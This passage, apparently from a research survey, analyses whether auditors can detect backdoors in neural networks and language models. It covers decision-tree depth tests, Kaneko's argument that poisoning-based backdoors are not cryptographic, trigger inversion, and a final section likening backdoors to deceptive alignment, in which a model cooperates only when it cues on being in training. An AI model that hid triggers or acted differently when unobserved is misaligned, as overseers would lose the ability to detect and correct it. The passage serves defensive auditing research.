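Christiano and colleagues' positive result for decision trees bears most directly on whether weights alone can reveal a hidden mechanism. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and follows branches to a leaf, which gives the answer. The defence rejects a suspect input if its leaf is too deep. It needs no examples and takes only as long as evaluating the tree once.

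A short calculation shows why this works when every string of bits is equally likely. A leaf at depth k fixes k bits, so 1/2ᵏ of inputs reach it. Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth j in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits fixed by either leaf, which is at least 1/2ᵏ⁺ʲ of all inputs. If they disagree on at most 1/2⁴⁰ of inputs, or about one in a trillion, then k + j is at least 40, so one of the two leaves must be at depth 20 or more. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep in it with a probability of at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

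Because the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf's depth shows how rarely they reach it, whereas nothing in the toy network's W shows how rarely inputs activate its third unit. Real inputs are not uniformly random, so an auditor would need data to learn which leaves they rarely reach.

Extending the idea to other structures is hard even with uniform inputs. The paper includes an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input. No part of the formula is idle, because on random inputs each gate receives every possible pattern of signals at least an eighth of the time. If a network contained something similar, an auditor who searched a parameter decomposition for subcomponents that ordinary text never uses would find nothing. An equivalent formula does have a part that is almost always idle, so Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting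 formulas before inspecting them.

### Backdoors that arrive through training data

These impossibility results assume that the attacker can choose the weights or the random numbers. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker cannot get cryptographic protection for a backdoor.

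Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The rule might be "contains the phrase Quartz ledger" or something far more complicated. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the verifier influences training only through labels that mark each example as a trigger or not. The architecture, the settings and the random numbers don't depend on the verifier, and the training examples come from the same distribution as the ones used to test the backdoor.

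Suppose the attacker trains on 1,000 labelled examples and gets a model that shows the payload on nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs. Anyone can then recognise triggers by training on the same examples and checking whether the resulting model shows the payload, which amounts to learning the verifier from 1,000 examples. An auditor with 1,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can do this too, about as well as the attacker. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a verifier, no attacker can install it by poisoning. A secret key doesn't change this, because the auditor can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights got there through the labels.

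Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One verifier checked whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. The other added up all 16 numbers using secret weights, took the remainder after division by 1,024 and checked whether it was at least 512. The table gives the range across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50 percent.

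| Verifier | Attacker, new inputs | Auditor, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

The attacker and the auditor both succeed on the easy verifier and both fail on the hard one. In a further test, the verifier required up to ten strings to appear together. The number of examples was roughly tripled at each step, and the auditor needed either the same number as the attacker or the next number up.

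### How much the argument gives an auditor

The argument seems to show that a poisoner cannot install a rule that only a key holder can satisfy and that nobody can learn from labelled examples. It helps auditors much less, mainly because Kaneko assumes that the auditor already has labelled triggers. If the verifier looks for one nine-token phrase, anyone could find the phrase by comparing a handful of triggered texts, but an auditor with no such texts would still have to search for it. Kaneko states that the results concern only reconstructing the verifier, not detecting a backdoor, producing a trigger or removing the behaviour, and that the remaining barrier is getting representative examples.

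Reconstructing the verifier is also a weak goal for an auditor who has the model. If they know what the payload looks like, they can approximate the verifier by running the model on an input and checking for the payload. This is true however the backdoor was inserted, including for the kinds of backdoor where Goldwasser and colleagues proved that finding a trigger is infeasible. The difficulty in those cases is finding an input that the verifier accepts, and learning a verifier from examples doesn't make that easy.

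The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In the experiment with the secret weighted sum, Kaneko counts the attack as a failure because the model didn't recognise new triggers, but it had memorised many of the old ones. Its accuracy of 82 percent on the training inputs, averaged equally over triggers and non-triggers, means that it showed the payload on at least 64 percent of the 10,000 triggers. An attacker who kept that list would have thousands of working triggers, and the auditor's attempt to learn the rule would fail. Such an attack would be clumsy, because the models also showed the payload on 8 to 30 percent of new non-triggers. A fixed list is also easier to block once somebody has it, but many attackers need only one trigger that works.

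Kaneko's most useful evidence for auditors comes from a test in which the auditor had no labelled triggers. An existing trigger-inversion method, PICCOLO, proposed candidate strings, and the backdoored model's behaviour supplied the labels. This worked as well as perfect labels when the verifier required one or two strings, and needed about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The inversion method searched for inputs that produce the exact payload sentence, so the auditor had to know the payload but not the triggers.

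Khilar describes the success in reading trigger words from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's result. That seems to overstate what the theorem covers, because it applies only to auditors who have triggered examples, and Khilar's auditor has none. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any particular test, including Khilar's, will work against an informed attacker.

### Built, poisoned and unplanned mechanisms

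If an adversary built the weights, the results of Goldwasser, Bogdanov, Choudhary and their colleagues apply to the kinds of network they cover. For those networks, no efficient method can recover the trigger either, because, as Khilar points out, an auditor who found a candidate trigger could test it and so detect the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues' result on circuits goes further, since even seeing the trigger in use may not help. These results don't show that a typical tampered model is undetectable, but a clean result from a weight analysis can't rule out tampering by a capable adversary. The auditor has to rely on control over training or on defences that don't require detecting the backdoor.

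If the backdoor came from poisoned data, Kaneko's theorem rules out verifiers that nobody can learn. No theorem guarantees that the weights will reveal the trigger, or even the presence of a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually fails to meet their white-box definition of undetectability, because simple spectral methods have found traces of it. The practical question is how to get examples that contain the trigger, which can sometimes be extracted from models that reproduce memorised training data.

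The definitions of undetectability compare a supplier's tampering with honest training, so they don't apply to a mechanism that nobody planted and honest training produced. Bogdanov and colleagues' result still shows that honest training can produce a network with behaviour that is infeasible to find. Their honest networks also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. No efficient algorithm can find these pairs, and nobody holds a key to them. The proof covers only these near-collisions, not a model that changes its behaviour under some condition.

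Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves cooperatively when cues suggest that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. They note that the analogy is imperfect because their game picks the trigger at random, whereas a condition that arises in training depends on the architecture and the data. A defence that relearns the normal behaviour may therefore learn the same bad disposition, since a similar process produced that disposition in the original model. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how the model computes its answer, as the decision-tree test does, but they have few examples.

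Kaneko's argument helps little here because nobody has labelled any inputs as triggers. If the trigger condition occurred in the training data, the developer has examples of it but doesn't know which they are. If the model generalised to a condition that never occurred there, the developer has no examples.

A developer can examine the whole training process, unlike the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game. In their circuit example, a defender who knew the secret used to build the original function could easily recognise the trigger. They suggest that a developer's training data and records might play the same role as that secret, and call for research on games that give the defender this information.
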